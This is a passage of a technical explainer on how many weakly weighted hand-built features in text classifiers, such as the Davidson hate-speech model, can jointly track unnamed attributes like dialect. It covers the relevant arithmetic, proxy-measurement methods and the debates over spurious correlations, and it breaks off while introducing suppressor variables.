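# Latent attributes in classifiers built from hand-made features

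## What a hand-built text classifier is made of

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as spam or not spam, a strong essay or a weak one, abusive or harmless. In one long-established method, a person decides what the program will measure. Each measurement is a hand-built feature, such as the number of words in a message or the presence of a certain phrase. A training procedure then uses examples labelled by people to give each feature a weight. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

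In a text classifier built from hand-made features, hundreds or thousands of small weights can together track a latent attribute, a property with no feature of its own, such as a writer's dialect, a publisher's house style or the wealth of a neighbourhood. This can make the classifier harder to inspect than it looks, even though every feature has a name and every weight is on record.

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical hand-built classifier in enough detail to examine its parts. The classifier sorts tweets into hate speech, language that is offensive but not hateful, and neither. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members.

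### The features

Most of the features are n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items, here words. Davidson and colleagues converted each tweet to lower case, reduced each word to its stem (so that "hating" and "hated" count as one word) and recorded every run of one, two or three words. "You people are trash" gives four single words, three pairs and two triples.

A raw count would give common words too much influence, so the value of each n-gram is its TF-IDF score, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its simplest form the score is

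tf × log(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the tweet, N is the number of tweets in the collection and df is the number of tweets that contain the n-gram. In a collection of 24,802 tweets, a word that occurs once in the tweet and in 20 tweets overall scores about 7.1. A word that 10,000 tweets contain scores about 0.9.

A second set of n-grams uses parts of speech. Software tags each word in the tweet as a pronoun, plural noun, past-tense verb and so on, and the features record sequences of one to three tags, which preserve the tweet's grammar but not its vocabulary.

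Two readability scores come next, the Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which Davidson and colleagues included to capture the "quality" of a tweet. The first is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

and the second combines the same two ratios with different constants. Tweets rarely divide neatly into sentences, so Davidson and colleagues fixed the number of sentences at one. That small repair changes what the score measures, because words per sentence is now simply the number of words. A tweet of 12 words and 15 syllables scores about 89, and one of 24 words and 30 syllables scores about 77, although its words are no harder. A feature with "readability" in its name is partly a measure of length.

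The sentiment scores come from VADER, a lexicon made for social media. A lexicon is a fixed word list, and each entry in VADER has a rating from negative to positive. VADER gives each text a negative, a neutral, a positive and a compound score (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes, 2019, *Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6*).

The remaining features are indicators and counts of hashtags, mentions of other users, retweets, web links, characters, words and syllables. Sadri (2024), in *Addressing Bias and Improving Transparency in Automated Hate Speech Detection Systems*, re-ran the released code and listed every feature outside the two n-gram families. These seventeen features include the number of distinct words and the average number of syllables per word, and none refers to hatred or to any group of people.

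### From features to a probability

Logistic regression turns these measurements into a probability. For a tweet with feature values x₁ to xₙ, the model computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant, the score of a tweet whose features are all zero. The second line converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and each positive contribution raises the probability. Training searches for the weights and constant that give the highest probability to the labels in the examples.

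With thousands of features and a limited number of examples, that search will also fit coincidences, such as a rare phrase that happened to occur in two hateful tweets. Regularisation counters this by adding a penalty for large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of each weight. The penalty per unit is the same however small the weight is, so a feature that improves the fit by less than the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises the square of each weight. Shrinking an already small weight barely reduces this penalty, so weights get smaller without reaching zero. L2 also tends to spread weight across similar features. If two features always have the same value, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions as 1 and 0, with half the penalty.

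Davidson and colleagues first used a logistic regression with L1 regularisation to reduce the number of features, then a logistic regression with L2 regularisation as the final model. *Hate Speech Detection on Twitter: Feature Engineering v.s. Feature Selection*, a separate analysis of the same kind of classifier, reports that automatic selection removed over 90 per cent of carefully engineered features and kept mostly generic ones.

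The table below shows the arithmetic for the message "you people are trash again today". The message, weights and values are invented, and a real model would have far more rows.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word "trash" (TF-IDF) | 5.0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Word pair "you people" (TF-IDF) | 6.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Tag pair pronoun + plural noun (TF-IDF) | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
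| Compound sentiment | −0.4 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Number of words | 6 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

The contributions add up to 2.90. With a constant of −3.50, the sum is −0.60 and the probability of hate speech is about 0.35. If we delete "again today" and hold the other values fixed, the drop in word count to 4 raises the sum to −0.50 and the probability to about 0.38, even though the insult is the same.

Three categories require three such models, one for each category against the other two. The program runs all of them and assigns the label with the highest probability. If the "offensive" model returned 0.55 for this message and the "neither" model 0.15, the label would be offensive.

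### The data and the scores

Davidson and colleagues collected their training examples by searching Twitter for terms from a lexicon compiled by Hatebase, a website where internet users list terms they regard as hate speech. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets, and from these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained lexicon terms. At least three paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower read each tweet, with instructions to judge the context and not just whether a word appeared. The researchers used the majority decision as the label and discarded tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

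A majority of annotators labelled only 5 per cent of the tweets hate speech, and all of them agreed on that label for 1.3 per cent. A majority labelled about 76 per cent offensive, and most of the rest were neither. The released file is slightly smaller, and *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) counts 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 ordinary tweets in it. A classifier that labelled every tweet in the file offensive would be 77 per cent accurate.

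That imbalance matters for reading the results. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, giving an F1 of 0.51. An unweighted average of the three categories' F1 scores could not reach 0.90 with one of them at 0.51, so the overall figure must be weighted toward the large offensive category. At these rates, the classifier would find about 870 of the 1,430 hateful tweets in the released file, miss about 560, and wrongly flag about 1,100 others as hate speech.

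Even these scores may be too high. Davidson and colleagues trained the final version on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets, and they do not say whether the published scores come from that run. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, later trained a simpler model on 80 per cent of the tweets and tested it on the other 20 per cent. For hate speech, its precision was 0.32, its recall 0.53 and its F1 0.40. This model used only word n-grams, so some of the drop may come from the missing features.

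The classifier's errors depend on the words a tweet contains. It gave the highest hate scores to tweets with several racial or homophobic slurs. A tweet declaring that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to live in the United States contained no slur, and the classifier labeled it "neither".

### What the designers chose and what training set

Davidson and colleagues chose the three categories, the lexicon behind the search, the kinds of feature, the maximum n-gram length and the type of model. Crowdworkers labelled the tweets. Training determined everything else: which features survived the L1 step, the sign and size of each remaining weight, and the constant. For example, the designers included tweet length as a feature, but its weight came from training on the labels, and nobody decided in advance how length should affect the classification.

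Sadri reports that the number of words heavily influenced hate-speech classification on the original data and mattered less on a newer dataset. Sadri noticed this while repairing code, not in a controlled test. The usual test is an ablation, in which an experimenter removes a group of features, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops. Davidson and colleagues did not run one, and *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2019) points out that it is therefore unclear which features predict hate speech best.

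*HierSentNet* (2024) later reports the effect of adding sentiment features to classifiers on the Davidson tweets. In the settings that gave rare categories extra weight in training, macro-F1, which averages the categories equally, changed by between −0.6 and 0.0 points. Polarity could not separate hateful from offensive tweets, since both are negative. A feature can thus sound relevant to the task and add nothing. Length, which has no apparent relevance, may still influence the classifier's output.

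### Latent attributes and their neighbours

A latent attribute is a property of the text or its author that the classifier's score tracks through a combination of features, even though no feature explicitly represents it and no designer specified it. If two groups of texts deserve the same label but differ in the attribute, their scores differ systematically. Dialect is the best-known case for this dataset. In the 2019 retraining, Davidson and colleagues found that the classifier gave the hate label to tweets in African-American English more often than to tweets in Standard American English.

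One older term for part of this is "proxy", which means a feature or combination of features that is statistically associated with an attribute and influences the output. The score tracks the attribute through the proxy. A single feature, such as a postcode, can be a proxy for income, but a latent attribute in the sense used here needs a combination of features.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a benchmark because of a regularity in how the data were collected, and fails where that regularity is absent. Some latent attributes are shortcuts, but others predict the label just as well outside the benchmark. The objection to those is that nobody agreed to their use.

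An artifact is a regularity in the dataset produced by the collection or labelling process. The Hatebase lexicon contains "charlie" and "bird", words that people seldom use hatefully, and harmless tweets entered the Davidson sample because they contained them. In that sample, such a word probably indicates that a tweet is harmless, but only because of the search method. In statistics, a confound is a third factor associated with both the features and the label, so that the features predict the label without having any bearing on it. If most of the hateful examples came from one week's quarrel about a football match, football would be a confound.

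Two other faults produce unfair scores and need separate treatment. One is a badly chosen label. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the crowdworkers tended to regard racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as merely offensive. A classifier that repeats this judgement is reproducing its labels faithfully, so the remedy is to relabel the tweets. The other fault is a single biased feature. Davidson and colleagues' 2019 paper describes how Dixon and others tested Google's Perspective, which rates the toxicity of comments, and found high scores for innocuous statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had occurred disproportionately in toxic training examples. An inspector can test a single suspect word, but a latent attribute has no such word, and every weight that contributes to it may look harmless.

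### Boosted trees, fastText and present use

Some classifiers over hand-built features use decision trees instead of a weighted sum. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether a tweet is longer than ten words or contains a link, and assigns a score based on the results. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In these models, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so no single weight describes it. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common software packages for boosted trees.

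Fortuna and colleagues trained XGBoost on a dataset of racist and sexist tweets using six hand-built features: two counts based on Hatebase and the four VADER scores. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 on test messages. When they added fifty values from a neural network, the score rose to 0.78.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced FastText, a fast linear classifier over n-grams. Training gives each word and n-gram a vector, a short list of numbers. FastText averages the vectors of all the n-grams in a document. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) describes the next step as applying a linear model to the average. To save memory, FastText assigns n-grams to a fixed number of slots, 10 million if it uses only word pairs and 100 million otherwise, so different n-grams can share a slot.

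fastText is still a weighted sum, even though its learned vectors make it look like a small neural network. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that any fastText classifier with N categories has an equivalent whose vectors have only N numbers. In that equivalent, each n-gram effectively has one weight per category, much as in the Davidson model.

By 2021, neural networks had already overtaken hand-built classifiers in well-resourced languages. *A simple language-agnostic yet very strong baseline system for hate speech* (Bestgen, 2022) describes a contest entry from that year that used only character n-grams, fed to logistic regression or LightGBM. The system came 23rd of 56 in the two-category English task, but 4th of 25 in Marathi and 2nd of 24 in the four-category Hindi task.

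In 2025 and 2026, hand-built features are still used where the volume of text makes a large model expensive, or where an operator has to explain a score. Developers of language models use fastText to select training text, and some essay-scoring engines and fraud-risk models work from measurements that people chose. The Davidson tweets are still used too, and Kim (2025) trained and tested hate-speech classifiers on them in a thesis, eight years after CrowdFlower workers labeled them.

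## How many weak features add up to an attribute nobody named

A single word count is poor evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose that British writers use "whilst" slightly more often than American writers do. Most texts by either group will not contain the word, so guessing an author's nationality from it would be little better than tossing a coin. A classifier that combines hundreds of features, each weakly related to nationality, can do much better.

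### The arithmetic of weak features

In a simple model, two equally large groups of texts, A and B, are described by n features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Every feature has a slightly higher average in group A, by d standard deviations. The features are independent within each group, so once the group is known, one feature's value carries no information about another's.

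Now add the features up. Each one contributes d to the difference between the groups, so the average sums differ by n × d. The spread grows more slowly. For independent features the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the sum has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the groups is

(n × d) / √n = d√n

The random ups and downs of different features partly cancel, while the small differences between the groups all point the same way and accumulate.

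To guess which group a text belongs to, place a cut halfway between the two average sums and assign everything above it to A. The cut lies d√n/2 standard deviations from each average. A sum of many independent features has an approximately bell-shaped distribution, so the guess is correct with probability

Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The table gives the results for d = 0.1, a difference so small that the two groups overlap almost completely on any one feature. Its last column is for features with a slight correlation.

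| Number of features | Correct guesses, independent features | Correct guesses, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 69% | 64% |
| 400 | 84% | 67% |
| 1,600 | 98% | 69% |

Geneticists have long relied on the same effect, in which many weak measurements together can reveal groupings that nobody had named. *Diversity and its causes*, an article on the biologist Richard Lewontin, explains that researchers can cluster people by continental origin by combining small differences in the frequency of gene variants across many genetic markers. The article also cites a study that divided 2,039 British people into 17 ancestry groups.

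### Why correlation sets a limit

Real text features are not independent. A long text raises most word counts at once, and a text about football raises "goal", "match" and "referee" together. If any two features have a correlation of ρ within a group, the variance of their sum is no longer n but

n + n(n − 1)ρ

For 400 features and a correlation of 0.01, the second term is 1,596, about four times the first. The standard deviation of the sum rises from 20 to almost 45, and the gap between the groups falls from 2 standard deviations to about 0.9. The cut now classifies 67 per cent of texts correctly instead of 84. Adding more features barely helps, because the gap can never exceed d/√ρ, which is 1 in this example, the same gap that 100 independent features would give.

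Neuroscientists met this problem when they asked why an animal with many nerve cells is often no better at detecting a faint signal than one of its cells. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes the early answer, which was that pooling uncorrelated cells steadily improves detection, but correlated noise limits the gain. In later theory, according to *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, detection stops improving only when noise moves the cells' activity in the same direction as the signal does.

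That qualification matters for text. In the example above, every feature leans towards group A, and the shared noise also pushes every feature the same way, so a long text from group B looks like a text from group A. Suppose instead that 200 features lean towards A and the other 200 towards B. A classifier would give the second set negative weights. A long text would raise both sets equally, so the effect of length would cancel, and accuracy would return to 84 per cent with the same correlation of 0.01. The average correlation between features is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier can extract from them.

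### Why training rewards the sum

A correlation between the label and the attribute in the training data is enough for this to happen, even if the designer does not want to identify the group.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts labelled abusive come from group A, and 20 per cent of those labelled harmless. A feature whose average is 0.1 higher in group A is then 0.06 higher among the abusive texts. The difference has shrunk, but it has the same sign for every feature that leans towards A. If logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, it gives every text a probability of one half. It then improves the fit by moving the weight of feature j in proportion to

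Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

which is a sum over all texts i. Here yᵢ is 1 for an abusive text and 0 for a harmless one, pᵢ is the model's current probability, and xᵢⱼ is the value of the feature. With equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts, the first step raises the weight of every feature that is more common in the abusive ones. All 400 weights go up a little. The procedure compares each feature only with the label and the current errors, and it has no information about groups. The result is nevertheless a sum that separates A from B.

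The sum helps with the training objective. If it identifies the group 84 per cent of the time, and the features have no other connection with the label, it predicts the label correctly about 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy will be about the same on a test set drawn from the same collection, because the label is correlated with the attribute there too.

How much of the sum remains depends on the model's other features and its regularisation. The formula uses the errors yᵢ − pᵢ, so if other features already predict the label well, little error is left for the group to explain. An L1 penalty removes many weak features, while an L2 penalty keeps them with smaller weights and so should let more of their effects add up.

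### Measuring a proxy inside a model

The group in these examples is known, and the whole score tracks it. In a real classifier, part of the score may track an attribute while the rest serves a legitimate purpose. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines proxy use in a way that applies to such parts. The definition is for linear regression, where the output is the weighted sum itself. In logistic regression, one can apply it to the weighted sum before the conversion to a probability.

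Their first step is to define the parts. If the model is

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

then a component is any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

in which every α lies between 0 and 1. In other words, a component keeps anything from none to all of each weighted feature. The fractions are there because a mixture such as all of one term and half of another may track the attribute better than any selection of whole terms.

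Two numbers then describe a component. Its association with an attribute Z is the squared correlation between them:

Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

This runs from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Its influence is its variance as a share of the variance of the output:

Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

The second formula comes from imagining that we replace the value of P in one person's record with the value from another randomly chosen person and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. The average squared change in the output is proportional to the variance of P. A component that varies little therefore can't change anyone's score much, even if it closely tracks the attribute.

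A model has proxy use of Z if at least one component meets the chosen thresholds for both association and influence. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 means a correlation of about 0.22.

Consider a model with 200 weighted terms that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Fifty of them each have an association of 0.01 with the writer's dialect, which is a correlation of 0.1, and all fifty push the score in the same direction. An inspector who used the 0.05 threshold would pass every one of them. For the component that contains all fifty, the covariances add up to 50 × 0.1 = 5 units and the variance to 50 units. The association is

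5² / 50 = 0.5

and the influence is 50/200 = 0.25. Half the variance of this component goes with dialect, and the component supplies a quarter of the variance in the scores. Yeom and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a search of a crime-prediction model turned up a component of 58 variables with a stronger association with race than any single input had.

### Why equal average scores do not rule out a proxy

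A common check on a classifier is to compare the average scores of two groups. If the averages differ, the model must contain a proxy of some strength, because its entire output is a component with an influence of 1 and an association above zero. Equal averages are much weaker evidence that the model contains no proxy.

If 100 of the other terms in the 200-term model each have a correlation of 0.05 with dialect in the opposite direction, their covariances add up to −5. This exactly offsets the first fifty terms, so the two dialect groups have the same average score. But the first fifty terms still form a component with an association of 0.5 and an influence of 0.25. A writer whose text contains many of the features behind those terms and few of the offsetting ones still gets a score that depends on dialect. The balance may also fail on a different set of texts. If the offsetting features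 occur mainly in long texts, the groups' averages will differ again on short ones.

Yeom and colleagues give an example from predictive policing in which someone takes a racially discriminatory risk model and lowers the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The members whose scores did not change are no better off. The researchers add that the US Supreme Court has ruled that equal average outcomes are not a complete defence against a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not.

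The definition can also count a component as influential when the rest of the model cancels its effect. Suppose a model contains the same word count twice, with weights of 1 and −1. The two terms always cancel, so the count never affects any score, yet either term alone is a component and may pass both thresholds. An influential component is therefore a reason to check how the rest of the model responds to the same texts, but it does not yet prove that any score is wrong.

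### Additive and interactive combinations

Each feature so far has carried a little information about the attribute. Features can also carry none individually and still determine it together.

Suppose two publishers' texts are described by two yes-or-no features, whether a text uses British spelling and whether it puts a comma before "and" in a list. Half of the first publisher's texts have both features and half have neither. Half of the second publisher's texts have only British spelling and half have only the comma. Each feature appears in half of each publisher's texts, so neither helps to identify the publisher alone, but the two together always identify it.

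A weighted sum of the two features cannot represent this rule. Let b be the constant and let s and c be the weights for spelling and comma. To give the first publisher positive scores and the second negative ones, the model would need b + s + c and b to be positive, and b + s and b + c to be negative. Each pair adds up to 2b + s + c, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no weights work.

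A decision tree can learn the rule by testing the spelling first and then the comma. A tree that grows one test at a time may have trouble starting, because the first test doesn't help until the tree has made the second. Boosted trees can represent the rule only if their individual trees contain at least two tests in a row. Trees with a single test each only add up separate effects, as a weighted sum does.

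Designers can also build an interaction into a feature by hand. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no single word is informative. A linear model with word pairs as features gets all four reviews right because each pair has its own weight. But it may then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

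This difference guarantees that if every feature in a linear model has zero correlation with an attribute, every component does too, because a component's covariance with the attribute is the weighted sum of its features' covariances. The sum can still amplify weak associations. Checking each feature for exactly zero correlation would therefore be conclusive for a linear model, though not for trees, but no one has enough data to do it.

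### Fingerprints of authors and models

Authorship studies show weak features adding up in real text. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each language model as an author with a style. They counted sequences of two to four words, three to five characters and two to four part-of-speech tags, and trained boosted trees on the counts. A set of slight differences in how often each author used certain words and grammatical patterns distinguished one author from another.

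On a dataset of texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, the classifier reached F1 scores of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92 respectively. Logistic regression performed about as well as the trees in early experiments, which suggests that simply adding up the features captured most of the signal. In tests on seven models, changing the subject matter caused no statistically significant drop in performance, but testing on a model absent from the training data did. The classifier had therefore learned patterns specific to particular models rather than a general mark of machine writing.

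A classifier that adds up many small writing habits can be fragile. In the same experiments, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after a paraphrasing program rewrote the texts. The texts were 300 to 500 words long, and McGovern and colleagues warn that shorter ones may not contain enough signal. Frequencies measured on a short text are noisier, so each difference is smaller relative to the noise.

Researchers still use the method on language models newer than those of 2024. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a logistic regression that distinguishes eleven language models using up to 80,000 word and character n-grams and 43 measurements of style. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on style measurements, n-grams and text encoders because they proved more promising for identifying chat agents than fine-tuned generative models. *AuthBench* (2026), which compares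 47 neural models for recognising authors, still uses character n-grams as a reference point.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) allows a direct comparison of hand-built and learned features in classifiers trained to distinguish human writing from that of language models. No author appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was 0.867 with plain word counts, 0.868 with TF-IDF scores and 0.865 with LUAR, a neural network that converts a text into a numerical description of its style. The most important feature was "I've", with an importance of 0.026. If the importance scores add up to 1, as is usual, that is less than 3 per cent of the total.

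A fingerprint can identify a person without revealing anything else about them. *Project Hyperion Part I*, by the blogger philosophybear, tested whether writing style reveals affiliations as well as identity. The experiment used only posts that about 300 users from each of several Reddit forums had made elsewhere on the site. For users of a socialist forum, it also excluded posts in political forums. A logistic regression on LUAR descriptions distinguished these users from members of a general chat forum with an AUC of 0.88. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is chance. By the arithmetic above, about 280 independent features with d = 0.1 would produce that result.

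This blog experiment was not peer reviewed, and philosophybear attributes much of the result to demographics and subculture. The experiment also used a neural network to describe style. Word counts matched LUAR in the impersonation study, so they could plausibly recover some of the same affiliations, but that study had a different task.

### Larger datasets and the competency argument

If weak features matter this much, a dataset builder might try to remove every association between a single feature and the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that this gets harder as a dataset grows.

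"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines an ideal case, the competency problem, in which no single feature gives any information about the label. Exactly half of the reviews that contain "amazing" would be positive, because a competent reader knows that the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and judges the whole text.

Next they model a biased collector. The collector draws texts from this ideal collection but, on meeting a negative review that contains "amazing", discards it with probability r and draws again. Of the reviews with the word, all the positive ones remain and a share 1 − r of the negative ones. The proportion of positive reviews among them becomes

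1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias this is 0.5. If the collector discards one in ten, it is about 0.526, and collecting more texts the same way will not bring it back to 0.5.

More texts do make the deviation easier to detect. For a word that occurs m times, with an observed positive share of p̂, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / m)

At a share of 0.526, z is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences, 1.7 after 1,000 and 5.3 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words at once, which requires a z of about 5. Of these three sample sizes, only 10,000 is therefore large enough to make the bias statistically significant, and with more data, smaller biases would also become significant.

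They applied a three-label version of the test to SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote sentences that follow from, contradict or are neutral towards a given sentence. Very many words exceeded the threshold, including common ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Far fewer words exceeded it when they repeated the analysis on 24 per cent of the data.

A larger dataset gives the training procedure enough evidence to assign reliable weights to weaker features, which then accumulate, but it does not strengthen the bias towards any one word. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* that the test examines only one feature at a time. They trained logistic regressions on combined word counts, and on measures such as readability, to predict the correct answers in 19 benchmarks for language models. For some benchmarks the predictions were well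 above chance, even though a weighted sum of word counts involves no reasoning about cause or law. For others they were no better than guessing.

### Should any single feature be informative?

The sampling argument is mathematically sound. The premise that an ideal dataset has no informative words is more doubtful, and several replies have challenged it.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews as its test case. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 60 per cent of the sentences about pizza are positive, the word "pizza" is informative about sentiment. But replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the food. This term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), where it refers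 to the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. "Delicious" is also informative, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. A test of single-word correlations treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike.

Eisenstein also shows that a label can depend on words that are uninformative on their own. Suppose that writers negate half the time, so that "wasn't disappointing" is as common as "was delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it. Real writers do not negate so evenly, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences, so individual words are normally informative even in data collected without bias. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the harmful correlations, and recommends looking for features that are informative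 even though the label should not depend on them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against balancing as a remedy. Balancing single words still leaves informative pairs, as in their example of four reviews, and balancing pairs leaves longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave a model nothing to learn from. They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping, because readers fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

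Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features by how changing them affects the correct label. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant because changing it would not change the sentiment. The word "not" is necessary in many sentences because deleting it changes the correct label, but it is not sufficient to determine the label. In their experiments, removing a necessary feature from a neural model's internal representation significantly reduced the model's performance.

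Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful to someone who wants accurate sentiment scores, and object to it only when the task is meant to test whether a machine understands language. Most hand-built classifiers exist to produce accurate scores, so relying on an informative word is not a fault in them. The sampling argument still applies to these classifiers, since a large dataset will contain many weak associations and training will use them. Whether it should use them depends on the attribute they add up to.

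### When using an attribute is legitimate

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation illegitimate. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), a review of the research literature, identifies four grounds for objection. A correlation may be irrelevant to the task, fail on new data, differ from what a person would use, or cause social or ethical harm. Bell and Wang found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition.

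These grounds can conflict. For example, a hate-speech classifier might give higher scores to messages in one dialect. Dialect is irrelevant to whether a message degrades anyone, and the higher scores harm the dialect's speakers. But if annotators everywhere share the same prejudice, the correlation will hold on new data and the scores will match human readers' judgments. A developer who tested only for generalisation and agreement with people would find nothing wrong.

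Under US law, a job requirement that disadvantages one racial group can be lawful if the employer can show a sufficient reason for it. Yeom and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that promoted only workers with a high-school diploma. The requirement disadvantaged Black employees, and a diploma was a poor guide to who could do the new job.

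Yeom and colleagues turn this into a rule for models. An operator may declare one feature exempt, for example the number of previous convictions in a model of criminal risk. A proxy is then permissible if it stops being a proxy when the exempt feature is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute exceeds that of the exempt feature by no more than a small tolerance. The second condition stops an operator from using one justified feature to excuse a combination that tracks race more closely than the feature does.

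The choice of exemption is open to dispute. Some definitions of fairness allow scores to differ between groups when the recorded outcomes differ. Critics reply, as Yeom and colleagues note, that past discrimination may have shaped those outcomes, since convictions depend partly on whom the police chose to arrest. Researchers also disagree about what needs justifying. Yeom and colleagues treat any association with the protected attribute as suspect, whereas Kilbertus and others, whose work they discuss, count only causal links between the attribute and the output. Under Yeom and colleagues' stricter view, an operator has to justify counting a word that is more common in one group's writing, even if belonging to the group does not cause anyone to use it.

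## Why reading the weights does not reveal the attribute

Anyone with a linear classifier's file can sort the features by the size of their weights and read the top twenty. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives the usual justification, that the size and sign of a weight directly indicate the feature's contribution. This is correct for a single text, since each contribution is the weight times the feature's value. But the list is a much poorer guide to what the score tracks across many texts, because it doesn't show which features occur together.

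### How regularisation dilutes weights

L2 regularisation's tendency to share weight among similar features can hide a large group of them. If k features always have the same value and their weights add up to W, the penalty is lowest when each copy gets W/k, which makes it proportional to

k × (W/k)² = W²/k

Ten copies thus get a tenth of the weight each and together incur a tenth of the penalty. The lower penalty also leaves room for a larger W. In a simplified model, training minimises

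(W − 1)² + W²/k

where the first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The solution is W = k/(k + 1), or 1/(k + 1) for each copy. A single feature gets a weight of 0.5. A hundred copies get less than 0.01 each but add up to 0.99, so the group has almost twice the influence of the single feature, and each member has about a fiftieth of its weight.

With L1 regularisation, by contrast, training may keep one copy and drop the rest, because the penalty is the same however the copies share a positive weight. Someone reading the weights then sees one feature and cannot tell how many others could have replaced it.

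Text features are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are near copies. In a model that counts runs of three to five characters, the word "colour" contains nine features, from "col" to "olour". Other features occur together because of a writer's habits. Someone who writes "colour" is also more likely to write "whilst" and "organise".

The weighted sum in a logistic regression is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a document contains 190 yes/no features with a weight of 0.02 each, they add 3.8 to its log-odds, while one conspicuous word with a weight of 1.5 adds 1.5. If the document's probability would otherwise be 12 per cent, the word alone raises it to 38 per cent, and the 190 features alone raise it to 86 per cent. A model with thousands of features almost certainly has at least twenty with weights larger than 0.02, so none of the 190 appears in a list of the top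 twenty.

If every text contained 190 of these features, they would raise all scores equally and a lower constant would cancel them, so a large total is not enough to make a latent attribute. But suppose one publisher's articles contain 190 on average and another's contain 90. The features then create an average gap of 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 between the publishers' scores, which is still more than the conspicuous word adds. An inspector can calculate this gap only after sorting the articles by publisher, and would find no reason to do so in the list of weights. Deleting the top features and retraining the model would at least show how much of its accuracy depended on them.

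### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Let s be the signal that a designer wants to detect and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose there are two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

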